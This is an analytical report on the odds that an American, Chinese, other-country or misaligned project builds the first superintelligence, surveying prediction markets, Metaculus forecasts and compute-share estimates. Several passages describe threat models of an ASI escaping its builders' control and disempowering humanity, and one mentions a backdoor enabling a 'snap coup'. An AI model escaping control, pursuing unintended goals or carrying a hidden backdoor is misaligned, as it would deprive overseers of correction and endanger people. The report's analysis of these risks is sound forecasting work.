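# The odds of an American-led, Chinese-led, misaligned or other-country superintelligence

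## The four outcomes and what each would mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but more companies now openly aim to. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, lists Meta and China's Alibaba among them. People who expect ASI disagree about who, if anyone, will control it, and the possibilities fall into four outcomes. In an American-led outcome, a company or government project in the United States builds the first ASI and keeps it under control. In a Chinese-led outcome, a project in China does so, and in an other-country outcome, a project anywhere else does. In the misaligned outcome, the first ASI, wherever it is built, pursues goals that its builders did not intend and cannot correct.

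Few forecasters estimate the odds of all four outcomes together. Most published estimates are for related but different questions, so it helps to define the terms before reading the numbers.

### AGI, ASI and the time between them

Many forecasts concern an earlier milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Authors differ on which people and how much of the work. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines AGI by breadth, as skill across at least the range of intellectual tasks that a human can manage. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses the median human as the standard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the most competent humans, a much harder test that a system would presumably pass later. A review of the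 forecasting literature, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns decision-makers that AGI is a family of related concepts with different strategic implications. Two forecasters who expect the same events can therefore give different dates for AGI.

Definitions of ASI vary too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) defines it as a system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues have a stricter definition. Their ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. It should also need perhaps a tenth of the time. Both definitions exclude AlphaGo, which beat the best humans at Go but can do nothing else.

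Compute, the computing power (chiefly AI chips) available for training, running and experimenting with models, might help carry AI from the first milestone to the second. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly trends. Hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on hardware grows to about 2.5 times the previous year's level, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of each unit of computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute".

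Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to superintelligence. It could be short if AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues take that possibility seriously but do not forecast its speed. Growth of this kind usually meets obstacles and levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. The automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows where growth would start to level off.

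A project's lead is how many months it is ahead of the next one. Judging how much a lead matters requires a guess about how long takeoff will last. A six-month lead would matter little if takeoff lasted a decade, but it could decide the outcome if takeoff lasted four months.

### Who builds it and who controls it

An outcome counts as American-led, Chinese-led or other-country only if the builder keeps control of the superintelligence. If the builder loses control, the outcome is misaligned, regardless of where the system was built. For example, if a company in California builds the first superintelligence and it escapes the company's control, the outcome counts toward the misaligned share and adds nothing to the American-led share.

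| Who builds the first ASI | The builder keeps control | The builder loses control |
|---|---|---|
| An American company or government project | American-led | Misaligned |
| A Chinese company or government project | Chinese-led | Misaligned |
| A project in any other country | Other-country | Misaligned |

*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, follows a similar rule. It classifies any outcome in which an ASI destroys or disempowers humanity as an existential catastrophe, even if a single ASI then rules the world unopposed.

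The two right-hand columns differ mostly in alignment, which Amadori and colleagues describe as the technical problem of ensuring that an AI acts in accordance with its operators' goals. An ASI that serves a dictator with terrible goals is still aligned in this sense, so it belongs in the middle column, under the dictator's country.

The middle column also doesn't specify who within the country is in control. Amadori and colleagues point out that whoever commands an ASI could subvert any political or military authority above them, and that a single engineer with a hidden backdoor might be enough for a "snap coup". So an American-led ASI might answer to the president, to a company's management or to a faction inside either. Katzke and Futerman treat this as the last of three barriers to "winning". A state has to avoid a war with rivals who fear its project, then keep control of the system,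 and then survive the concentration of power at home, but the outcome counts as "American-led" if the project gets past only the first two.

*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* includes a story that fits none of the four outcomes. In it, the nuclear-armed states move all frontier AI development into a single datacentre complex, inspect one another, and build an ASI that answers to all their governments. Because Washington and Beijing are joint owners, the ASI is neither American-led nor Chinese-led, and "other-country" describes it badly.

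### Why being first might decide everything, or rather little

Most of the worry about who reaches superintelligence first rests on a concept from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and power large enough to allow "complete world domination", a phrase Mateusz quotes in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis.

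Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion about advanced AI into three doctrines. One of them, the dominance doctrine, holds that the first ASI confers this advantage. On this view, AI systems take over most of AI research, and the pace of progress then depends on how good one's best system already is. Even a small lead grows faster and faster until rivals can't close it. The leader then applies its AI to weapons, missile defence and cyberattack until it can easily disarm its opponents, including nuclear powers. Finally, it stops every other AI programme by threat or by force.

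Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the clearest advocate of this view. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a longer version of the same paper, he finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI, sets the payoff for coming second at about zero. Because the model assumes this payoff, its results are not evidence that second place is worthless.

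The dominance doctrine also assumes that the operators can keep the ASI under control. Adherents of the extinction doctrine accept most of its claims about speed and power but reject this premise. They expect humanity to lose control of ASI and become extinct or permanently disempowered. According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually all experts who think ASI is feasible soon agree that nobody could contain one built before the alignment problem is solved. The two camps differ over whether a solution will come in time. To the extinction camp, which country builds ASI first matters mainly because a race encourages the countries involved to cut corners on safety.

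People who hold the third doctrine, replacement, expect AI to take over some or most human tasks without overturning the economy or the system of sovereign states. They don't expect any country to get a weapon that beats all others, or a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. They also typically expect slower progress. In their view, the country that comes first would gain a great deal of money and perhaps some influence, but the country that comes second would survive as a sovereign state.

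The four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI safety company. The experts did not choose these labels for themselves, and the authors admit that the sorting is loose. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, under dominance for his hope that a coalition of democracies stays ahead, under replacement for his essay on AI's benefits, and under extinction for his estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse. The doctrines work better as a list of premises a person might hold than as a way to sort people into camps.

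According to Katzke and Futerman, building ASI first is decisive only if two conditions hold. Military capability has to grow extremely rapidly, because rivals would otherwise build their own systems and keep rough parity. The ASI also has to undermine nuclear retaliation, since a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities has not lost. They assume both conditions for the sake of argument. They doubt that AGI alone would be enough, because a state might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from inventing it. The CNAS think-tank report *Superpowers and AGI* also looks at how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power as AGI arrives.

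*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds the practical objection that, at current levels of cybersecurity, companies cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A competitor that steals them and has the skill to use and improve them immediately catches up.

Mateusz distinguishes whether some AI could in theory give a superpower a decisive advantage from whether the United States could get one in practice, soon enough to justify the effort. He doubts that the United States could. It was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose the governments it wanted. This is some reason to doubt that a country could use ASI to spread its political system. It is a weaker objection to the dominance doctrine, which requires only that the leader can shut down rival AI projects, because datacentres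 are easier to find and destroy than an insurgency. The theft objection seems more serious, although it also weakens if takeoff is so fast that stolen weights are out of date within weeks.

### Two meanings of a rival superintelligence

"A rival gets superintelligence" can mean two things. The rival's ASI may come first, which another row of the table covers. Or two or more separately built ASIs may exist at the same time, with none able to overrule the others, which is a competing-ASI outcome.

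The second event, a competing ASI, can occur alongside outcomes in the table. Suppose an American project builds the first ASI and keeps control of it, and a Chinese project finishes its own eight months later, before the Americans have gained a decisive advantage. That outcome is American-led, by the definition used here, and also a competing-ASI outcome. Because the two can overlap, their probabilities and those of the other outcomes need not add up to 100%.

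*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* uses "multipolar" to mean that no nation holds a decisive strategic advantage, and that this lasts until at least the end of the century. That includes a world with one jointly owned ASI, and a world in which the first builder wins outright and then gives its power away. The essay's figure for a multipolar outcome is therefore not an estimate of how likely several ASIs are to coexist.

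All four labels also assume that somebody builds an ASI, so any question with a deadline needs a fifth answer, that nobody has built one by then. This could happen because progress stalled, governments agreed to stop or a war intervened. The essay considers it very unlikely that superintelligence never arrives, but gives only about a 50% chance that the world reaches its settled state by the end of 2031, and treats that as nearly the same question as when ASI appears. On those numbers, a forecast that closed at the end of 2031 would have to leave about half its probability for "none yet".

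### Conditional probability

A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. The same essay has a compact example. Its author gives a 2/3 chance that the leading project aims for a unipolar outcome, in which one nation ends up in command, and a 1/4 chance that such an attempt, if made, avoids existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives 1/6, or about 17%, for a unipolar outcome that humanity survives. The figures for a multipolar outcome are 1/3 and 3/4, which make 25%. The remaining 58% is catastrophe. These are one person's judgements, but the method carries over directly to the table:

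P(American-led) = P(an American project is first) × P(it keeps control, given that it is first)

Someone can therefore be almost certain that an American company will build the first ASI and still, without contradiction, think an American-led outcome unlikely. Adherents of the extinction doctrine who expect the United States to be ahead hold this view. The second factor may also differ between countries, since a builder with a long lead can be more cautious than one with a rival close behind.

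### Why a forecast about AGI is not yet a forecast about ASI

The blogger Scott Alexander separates the milestones more carefully than most. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. He puts even odds on AI becoming obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI, though not necessarily the same AI in each field. He also estimates when AI will reach what he calls Bostromian superintelligence, meaning it could advance technology by a century in one year if it had its own laboratories and factories. His median for that is ten years after AGI, with a 25% chance of less than two years and a 25% chance of more than fifty. All these figures assume no nuclear war and no international pause on AI research.

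A larger group has answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, asked for the time from a "weak" AGI, a deliberately modest milestone, to the first superintelligent AI. In July 2025 the median of 320 forecasters was 29.9 months. The middle half of the distribution ran from about 8 to 120 months, and 12% of the probability lay beyond 600 months (fifty years). By October 2025, with 332 forecasters, the median had risen to 32.6 months. To count as superintelligent, the AI has to equal the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including cooking and professional sport. This test is odd because it requires physical skills that most definitions of ASI leave out, but not the wide margin of superiority that they specify. On a separate question about a superintelligent "oracle", roughly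 a system that answers questions, 240 forecasters had a shorter median of 22.4 months.

The width of these ranges matters a good deal for forecasting which country will build ASI first. If eight months separate AGI from ASI, the project that reaches AGI first will probably also reach ASI first. If the gap is ten years, rivals have time to copy the leader's methods, steal its models or build more datacentres, so even a confident forecast that an American company will reach AGI first is only weak evidence about who will build the first ASI.

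## What markets, forecasters and surveys say about who will be first

Most published forecasts of who will be first are about AGI, or about things much easier to check, such as which company's chatbot will lead a ranking at the end of the year. They come from Metaculus, where people submit probabilities that the site combines into a community forecast, and from prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and trades at 12 cents implies a chance of about 12%. Traders use real money on Kalshi and Polymarket and play money on Manifold.

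### Which company builds the first AGI

The most direct question is Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), which opened in August 2025. Its 61 forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. All three are American, so the United States gets at least 74.0%. Any probability given to other American developers, such as xAI, Meta, Microsoft or a US government project, would add to that.

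This report counts Alphabet's share as American, although its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. An AGI built there would belong to an American company, but the British government might dispute that classification if it wanted a say.

A panel beside an older Metaculus question, *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?*, shows that 78 people had answered by June 2026. Alphabet had 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4% and OpenAI 21.6%, or 81.1% together. Anthropic's gain of about eight points accounts for the whole rise. The option "Other" had 10.5%, and two further options shared the remaining 8.4%. So these forecasters gave China at most 18.9%, and presumably much less, since that share also covers Britain, France, Japan and every American company outside the top three.

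The sample is small, with 98 forecasters by October 2026, compared with about 1,900 for Metaculus's question about *when* the first general AI system will arrive. The forecast also moves slowly. In November 2025 the question still had 61 forecasters, and no company's forecast had moved by more than a percentage point. Perhaps nothing happened that autumn to change anyone's mind, but it seems at least as likely that few people were returning to update their forecasts.

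Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* uses a more detailed definition: the AI has to perform as well as human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. In November 2025, 60 traders put OpenAI and Microsoft (a single option) at 29%, Google at 24%, Anthropic at 12%, xAI at 10% and Meta at 6%, a total of 81% for these American companies. A Chinese company could win only as "another specific company", which was at 10% and also covers unlisted American firms. Governments were at 9%.

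Two of the rules distort these prices. The winner is whoever first reveals AGI in public, so a government that built it in secret would lose to a company that built it later but announced it first. And if nobody has human-level AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress. The Information reported that Manifold traders saw even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036. If they are right, the second rule will more likely than not decide the market, and the prices are mainly a forecast of who will be ahead at the end of 2029.

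Forecasters disagree about which company is most likely to be first. Alphabet leads on Metaculus, and The Information found Google DeepMind leading in two other Manifold markets, but OpenAI led this Manifold market. The disagreement hardly matters for which country comes first, because Alphabet and OpenAI are both American. Between April 2025, when the market had 51 traders, and November, Google gained four percentage points, Anthropic lost four and Meta gained almost five, while the American total rose from 80% to 81%.

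Metaculus also has two questions about what type of organisation will build the first AGI. In October 2026, 129 forecasters gave an 87% chance that the group behind it will be part of a for-profit corporation, and 97 gave an 11% chance that it will be part of a government project. Neither question separates countries, and OpenAI and DeepSeek are both companies. But the 11% covers government projects in every country, including the US, so it is an upper limit on the chance that Beijing takes over its companies' work and builds the first AGI as a state project.

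The 11% seems slightly at odds with another forecast on the site. The median date for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" is February 2028, more than two years before the median date for AGI itself, November 2030. Different people answered the two questions, so the forecasts may not conflict. But together they suggest that a government will start a crash programme and a company will still reach AGI first.

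### Which country comes first

The forecaster Matthew Barnett created a Manifold market called *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?*. In November 2025, 24 traders gave the United States 38% and China 22%. Singapore had 6%, Britain and India 5% each, the European Union and Switzerland 3% each, Canada 2%, South Korea about 1%, and "Other" 10%.

The American share is about half of what the company forecasts imply, and much of the difference comes from the market's wording. The market pays out on the first country, or body such as the EU, where AI pushes real economic growth above an annualised 30% for at least one quarter. That depends on where people use AI, which may not be where it was invented. A country could build the first superintelligence and then take years to approve the power stations and factories needed for that growth. Singapore could reach 30% with models built elsewhere,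 and a few very large projects would add a lot to growth in such a small economy. Barnett decides whether the growth is "clearly linked" to AI, and the market may stay open until 2070.

If only the United States and China were in the running, those prices would split 63 to 37 (38/60 and 22/60). That ratio is a market estimate that favours China, but it comes from 24 people betting play money on a different event.

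Despite its title, Manifold's *Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first?* does not forecast which country will be first. It resolves YES if a government body, major research organisation or established technology company in either country claims to have achieved AGI, and NO only if neither country has made such a claim by the end of 2030. The price, which estimates the chance of such a claim from either country by that deadline, was 55% in December 2025 and 60% in May 2026. Even as a forecast of announcements it is weak, because only three people had traded at each date.

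Other thin markets have similar problems. In November 2024, traders in Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible to everyone?* had "Developed by a Chinese company" at 34% and "Developed by an EU company" at 32%. These are separate yes-or-no bets, not shares of one total. Many of the other statements in the same market stood at exactly 50%, which suggests that hardly anyone had traded them. In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* had six traders and put OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI each at 12% to announce AGI before 2027, so its prices don't show which company is ahead.

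The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a more professional forecasting site run by the think tank RAND, also has a question that involves countries and AGI. *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025) had a deadline of 31 July 2026. A declaration counted only if an official said their own country had achieved AGI and used that term or its full name. A claim of "superintelligence" would not have qualified. Under the rules, forecasters should weigh the political incentives to make such a claim as well as technical progress, so a high forecast could just as easily have reflected expectations about political boasting as about AI capabilities.

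Individual experts' numbers can be just as hard to interpret. Julian Hazell wrote that the United States was much more likely than China to be the first to create transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), especially if it arrives within 5 to 15 years. He put 70% after the claim, which is his confidence that "much more likely" is right, not the chance that the United States will be first.

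The two can differ quite a bit. Suppose, for illustration, that "much more likely" means a 90% chance of an American win, and that the race is even if Hazell is wrong. Then the chance of an American win is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. When a reader suggested stating the chance directly, Hazell agreed that this would have been more informative.

Hazell had also put 65% on a passage about China being in second or third place. When the same reader pointed out that the passage contained three claims, Hazell gave them 90%, 90% and 80%. If the claims are independent, the probability that all three are true is just under 65%. Someone can therefore give a moderate probability to a whole passage while being fairly confident in each claim.

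Others give no number. *China-AI forecasts*, a 2024 forum post, calls it very unlikely that China could seriously challenge American and allied companies for transformative AI without political reforms, which it also considers very unlikely while Xi Jinping is alive. But two years later Clément Delangue, the head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, told CNBC he wouldn't be surprised if China began to dominate at the frontier in 2026 or 2027, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS reported in *AI-vd:n*. The site's headline, "China is winning the AI race", is a much stronger claim than his, since a person can be unsurprised by something they think has a 30% chance.

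### Whether a Chinese model will top a leaderboard

The real-money bets on who will lead in AI are on leaderboard rankings. The usual leaderboard is Arena, formerly LMArena, where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with a statistical method called Bradley–Terry, as the Brazilian newspaper Lance! explains in *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026). The method assigns each model a strength, and the chance that users prefer model A to model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A win over a strong model therefore raises a score more than a win over a weak one.

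Kalshi traders put the chance that a Chinese model will reach first place on Arena during the year at 12% in June 2026, according to Solflare's trading page for the contract, *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?* A similar Polymarket contract, *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?*, was at 8% in May. By June it had 195 traders and about $25,000 in trading.

Robinhood's brokerage page *Will a Chinese AI model reach #1 this year?* showed the 2025 version of the Kalshi contract at 3 cents in December 2025. The price was four times as high in June, but that doesn't mean China's prospects had quadrupled, because the June contract had more than six months to run and the December one had less than a month. A 12% chance over about six months is roughly 2% a month, which is no higher than the December price.

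These contracts also don't require a Chinese company to keep its lead. Under Polymarket's rules, it wins if it has the highest score at any point before the deadline, and Kalshi's published terms for a closely related contract require first place on only a single day. Leading on one fixed date is harder. In June 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* had Anthropic at 66%, Google at 13% and OpenAI at 11%, with the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek at 3% and 2%. That seems consistent with an 8–12% chance that a Chinese model reaches the top at some point and perhaps loses the place again.

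Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July showed why leaderboards are weak evidence. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, told Fortune (2026) that it "may be the single biggest release of the year". NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that within hours Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's coding leaderboard. But *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported that the lead was in front-end development, meaning the parts of websites that users see, and that Kimi K3 had only just entered the top ten in the overall ranking. The Polymarket contract uses the overall text ranking, so Kimi K3's release would not have triggered it.

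Traders still seemed to favor American companies after Kimi K3 came out. In mid-August, according to Lance!, Kalshi's contract on the best AI at the end of 2026 had Anthropic's Claude at 66.2%, OpenAI's ChatGPT at 14.5% and xAI's Grok at 9.4%. That left about 10% for Google and all the Chinese companies combined. The market had more than $8.7 million of trading.

A model can lead the overall ranking without being close to superintelligence. Voters reward answers they like, and both contracts use the ranking with "style control" switched off, so it doesn't adjust for length or attractive formatting. The ranking also leaves out systems that the public can't use. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it gave a much smaller group access to a companion model, Mythos 5. A laboratory close to superintelligence might have good reason to keep its best system private, and a rival that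 was well behind could then top the public ranking. The length of the lead would be more informative than the rank. NDTV cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones.

A narrower contract on Kalshi pays out on the company that leads the coding average on LiveBench, a benchmark that scores answers without user votes, on 31 December 2026. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), reported that in late August traders were paying almost 60 cents for Anthropic, which implies a probability of almost 60%. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a median of 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%. The market and the panel were therefore about 25 points apart on Anthropic's chances, with only four months to go and the current scores public. There is little reason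 to expect forecasts about AGI, which is years away and much harder to define, to be more accurate.

The contract also covers only nine companies, and all nine bets pay nothing if another company wins. The panel put the chance of that at 9.5%. One candidate was Abacus.AI, an American company in fifth place with a version of Kimi K3 that it had trained further. The original was ninth. If such a model came first, an American company would be leading with a system that a Beijing company had mostly built, and the answer to a question about "a Chinese model" would depend on how the judge interpreted the phrase. The same could happen with AGI, particularly if Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights.

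### From these numbers to superintelligence

| Source | Date | Question | Forecasters or money traded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 2025 | Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence? | 61 | Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2%, Anthropic 18.2% |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Who will develop the first AGI? | 78 | Alphabet 33.1%, Anthropic 26.4%, OpenAI 21.6%, Other 10.5% |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | Will a for-profit corporation's research group develop the first AGI? | 129 | 87% |
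| Metaculus | October 2026 | Will a government project's research group develop it? | 97 | 11% |
| Manifold | April 2025 | Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025? | 43 | OpenAI 32%, Google 17%, Anthropic 14%, a Chinese company 3% |
| Manifold | November 2025 | Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI? | 60 | Five American options 81%, another company 10%, a government 9% |
| Manifold | November 2025 | Where will the "AI revolution" first take place? | 24 | United States 38%, China 22% |
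| Manifold | May 2026 | Will China or the US announce 'AGI' first? | 3 | 60% that either does by the end of 2030 |
| Polymarket | May 2026 | Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31? | 195 (in June) | 8% |
| Solflare (Kalshi contract) | June 2026 | Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year? | – | 12% |
| Polymarket | June 2026 | Which company has best AI model end of 2026? | $14,778 | Anthropic 66%, Google 13%, OpenAI 11%, Moonshot 3%, DeepSeek 2% |
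| Lance! (Kalshi contract) | August 2026 | Which company will have the best AI on 31 December 2026? | $8.72 million | Anthropic 66.2%, OpenAI 14.5%, xAI 9.4% |

The questions closest to superintelligence are about the first AGI; none is about superintelligence itself. Forecasters agree fairly well on these, giving American companies about 80% or more and everyone else combined less than 20%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same sort of people use both sites and read the same news.

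China's share also seems to grow with the length of the forecast. Traders gave a Chinese company a 3% chance of leading the AGI race eight months later, and they gave China 22% in the growth market that may run until 2070. The questions are so different that this is only a hint, but it makes sense because today's lead matters less in a longer race.

The leader could also change between AGI and superintelligence. The Metaculus median for that gap has stayed close to its 2025 level, at 28.1 months in October 2026. The effect on the odds depends on how often a leader gets overtaken. For illustration, suppose an American project has an 85% chance of reaching AGI first, a foreign rival overtakes an American leader 15% of the time, and an American project overtakes a foreign leader 40% of the time. The chance that an American project builds the first superintelligence is then 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15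 × 0.40, or about 78%.

With a slower takeoff, the two rates of overtaking might be 30% and 50%, and the answer would fall to 67%. Nobody has measured these rates, so the exact results mean little, but an American lead in the AGI forecasts would keep the US the favorite even if overtaking were fairly common. Both results cover only who builds the system and don't subtract the chance that the builder loses control of it.

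## Why the United States is usually given the largest share

Forecasting sites mostly publish numbers without reasons. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has made one of the fullest public arguments for an American lead, and it is mostly about compute. In the scenario, China stays three to six months behind the United States through 2028. Many readers thought this underestimated China, and the group replied with the essay *Why America Wins*.

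### From a fivefold advantage to a lead of months

The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. The best chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which depends on equipment from the US and its allies. Since 2022 the US has barred TSMC from selling advanced chips to China.

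On these figures America has five times as much compute as China, but no single American project can use all of it. Google, probably the American company with the most, had about 15% of the world's total. OpenAI had 5–10%, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1%. Building the best AI depends on how much compute one project can bring together, and China might be better at that. In the scenario, Beijing starts pooling Chinese companies' chips in 2026 and gets two thirds of China's share, or 10% of the world's compute, into a single national project. American companies stay separate, but the leader grows to 15–20%, which is 1.5 to 2 times as much as the Chinese project has.

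The essay doesn't show how that ratio turns into months. For a rough conversion, take the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and suppose that both projects grow at that rate and use equally good algorithms. Then:

lag in months = 12 × log₁₀(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

A ratio of 1.5 gives a lead of about two months, and a ratio of 2 gives three and a half. Even the full fivefold gap between the countries would give only about eight months. Leads are short because everyone is growing so fast. If growth slowed to threefold a year, a ratio of 1.5 to 2 would give four to eight months.

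The AI Futures Project says it chose assumptions favourable to China. It assumes that American enforcement of the chip ban stays poor, that China pools most of its compute within about a year, and that the US pools hardly any. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the American lead grows.

The timing, however, favours the United States. The argument is about 2027 and 2028, when the group expected AI to start improving itself very quickly. The group agrees that China will be in a strong position if this happens in the 2030s, because by then China may be making large numbers of its own chips and its advantage in electricity will matter more. The group expects a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 if enforcement is weak, but a strong lead lasting until 2035 or beyond if it is strict.

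In October 2026, Metaculus's median forecast for "weak" AGI was September 2027. Adding the site's median gap of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence gives a date around the start of 2030. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but this date is close to when the group expects the American lead to run out if enforcement is weak.

### Whether more researchers could make up for fewer chips

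China has four times America's population and produces twice as many PhDs in science and engineering. It might therefore find more efficient algorithms for building and training AI, and so need fewer chips.

The AI Futures Project doubts this, partly because companies pick up algorithmic ideas from each other's papers and products and by hiring each other's researchers. That makes it hard for either country to keep a large lead. The group thinks that if there is a gap, the US is probably ahead. DeepSeek's R1 model seemed to be evidence against a US lead when early reports put its training budget at $6 million. But later analysis put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion, and DeepSeek had bought many of its chips just before the sanctions took effect.

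The group's main argument is that researchers need chips too, because they have to test their ideas. It models a case in which AI systems make the research workforce 1,000 times larger, with each AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, while compute stays the same. Progress becomes only 25 times faster. The group concludes from this that a two- to fourfold Chinese advantage in talent, which it grants only for the sake of argument, "barely even registers".

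That conclusion is too quick. The first few doublings of a workforce usually help more than later ones, so a poor return on a 1,000-fold increase doesn't imply a negligible return on a fourfold one. A standard formula from economics gives a rough idea of the size:

speed of progress = (researchers)^a × (compute for experiments)^(1−a)

If 1,000 times as many researchers make progress 25 times faster, *a* is about 0.47. The table uses this value to illustrate, not forecast, how China's speed compares with America's.

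| Chinese researchers, compared with American | Equal compute | Half the compute | A fifth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.4 times as fast | About the same speed | 0.6 times as fast |
| Four times as many | 1.9 times as fast | 1.3 times as fast | 0.8 times as fast |

China stays slower with a fifth of America's compute, even if it has four times as many researchers. But the essay's own comparison of the two leading projects is closer to the middle column, where the extra researchers roughly offset, or more than offset, the shortage of chips.

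The true value of *a* is probably lower than 0.47, because the imagined workforce consists entirely of top researchers and so increases talent by more than 1,000 times. The essay also points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. If that split reflects how useful each is, *a* is about one seventh, and four times as many researchers would speed up progress by only 22%. But OpenAI also needs compute to serve its customers, so its budget probably understates the value of researchers. The talent argument is therefore convincing if the gap in compute is fivefold, but shaky if it is only twofold.

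Algorithms could also matter more than the essay assumes if laboratories kept them secret. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, a year's worth of improvements amounts to a threefold gain. A Chinese laboratory that found such improvements and kept them secret could more than offset a twofold American advantage in chips, until the Americans found the same methods or stole them. An American laboratory could extend its lead in the same way. In *AI 2027*, both countries tighten security as the stakes rise, which makes such secrets easier to keep.

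### Who has the compute in 2026

China's share is smaller in newer data. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI's inputs, includes an October 2026 estimate based on customs records. Of the AI compute added since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

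This doesn't show that China's share fell from 15%, because the earlier figures came from different data. The AI Futures Project cited a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers to support its estimate. In May 2025, Epoch AI still put China's share at 15%, using data on clusters of AI chips. But that data covers only about 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned dashboard that also uses it.

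Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that China has about 11% of the world's AI compute, measured in gigawatts, and assumes that this share will rise to around 15% by 2031, in line with forthcoming work by the AI Futures Project. A gigawatt of older or less efficient chips does less computing, so this measure probably overstates China's share.

If China has 10% of the world's compute and pools two thirds of it, its national project gets 6.7%. An American leader with 15–20% would then have two to three times as much, a lead of about four to six months under the same conversion.

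But the leading American project may not have 15–20% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, an average of about 14% each. They rent much of their compute to customers or use it for other products. In May 2026, Epoch AI wrote that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier laboratories, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was growing faster than the world's total. xAI had only about 3% at the end of 2025.

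A pooled Chinese project with 6.7% would have had more than twice as much compute as xAI, and about as much as the essay's estimate for OpenAI. The compute argument is therefore stronger if the leading project belongs to Google, which owns its chips, than if it belongs to a smaller company that has to rent them.

### Chips that China makes, smuggles and rents

China's own factories are unlikely to change this soon. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output has less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

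The shortage is mainly of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory. If it had to rely on Chinese suppliers, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

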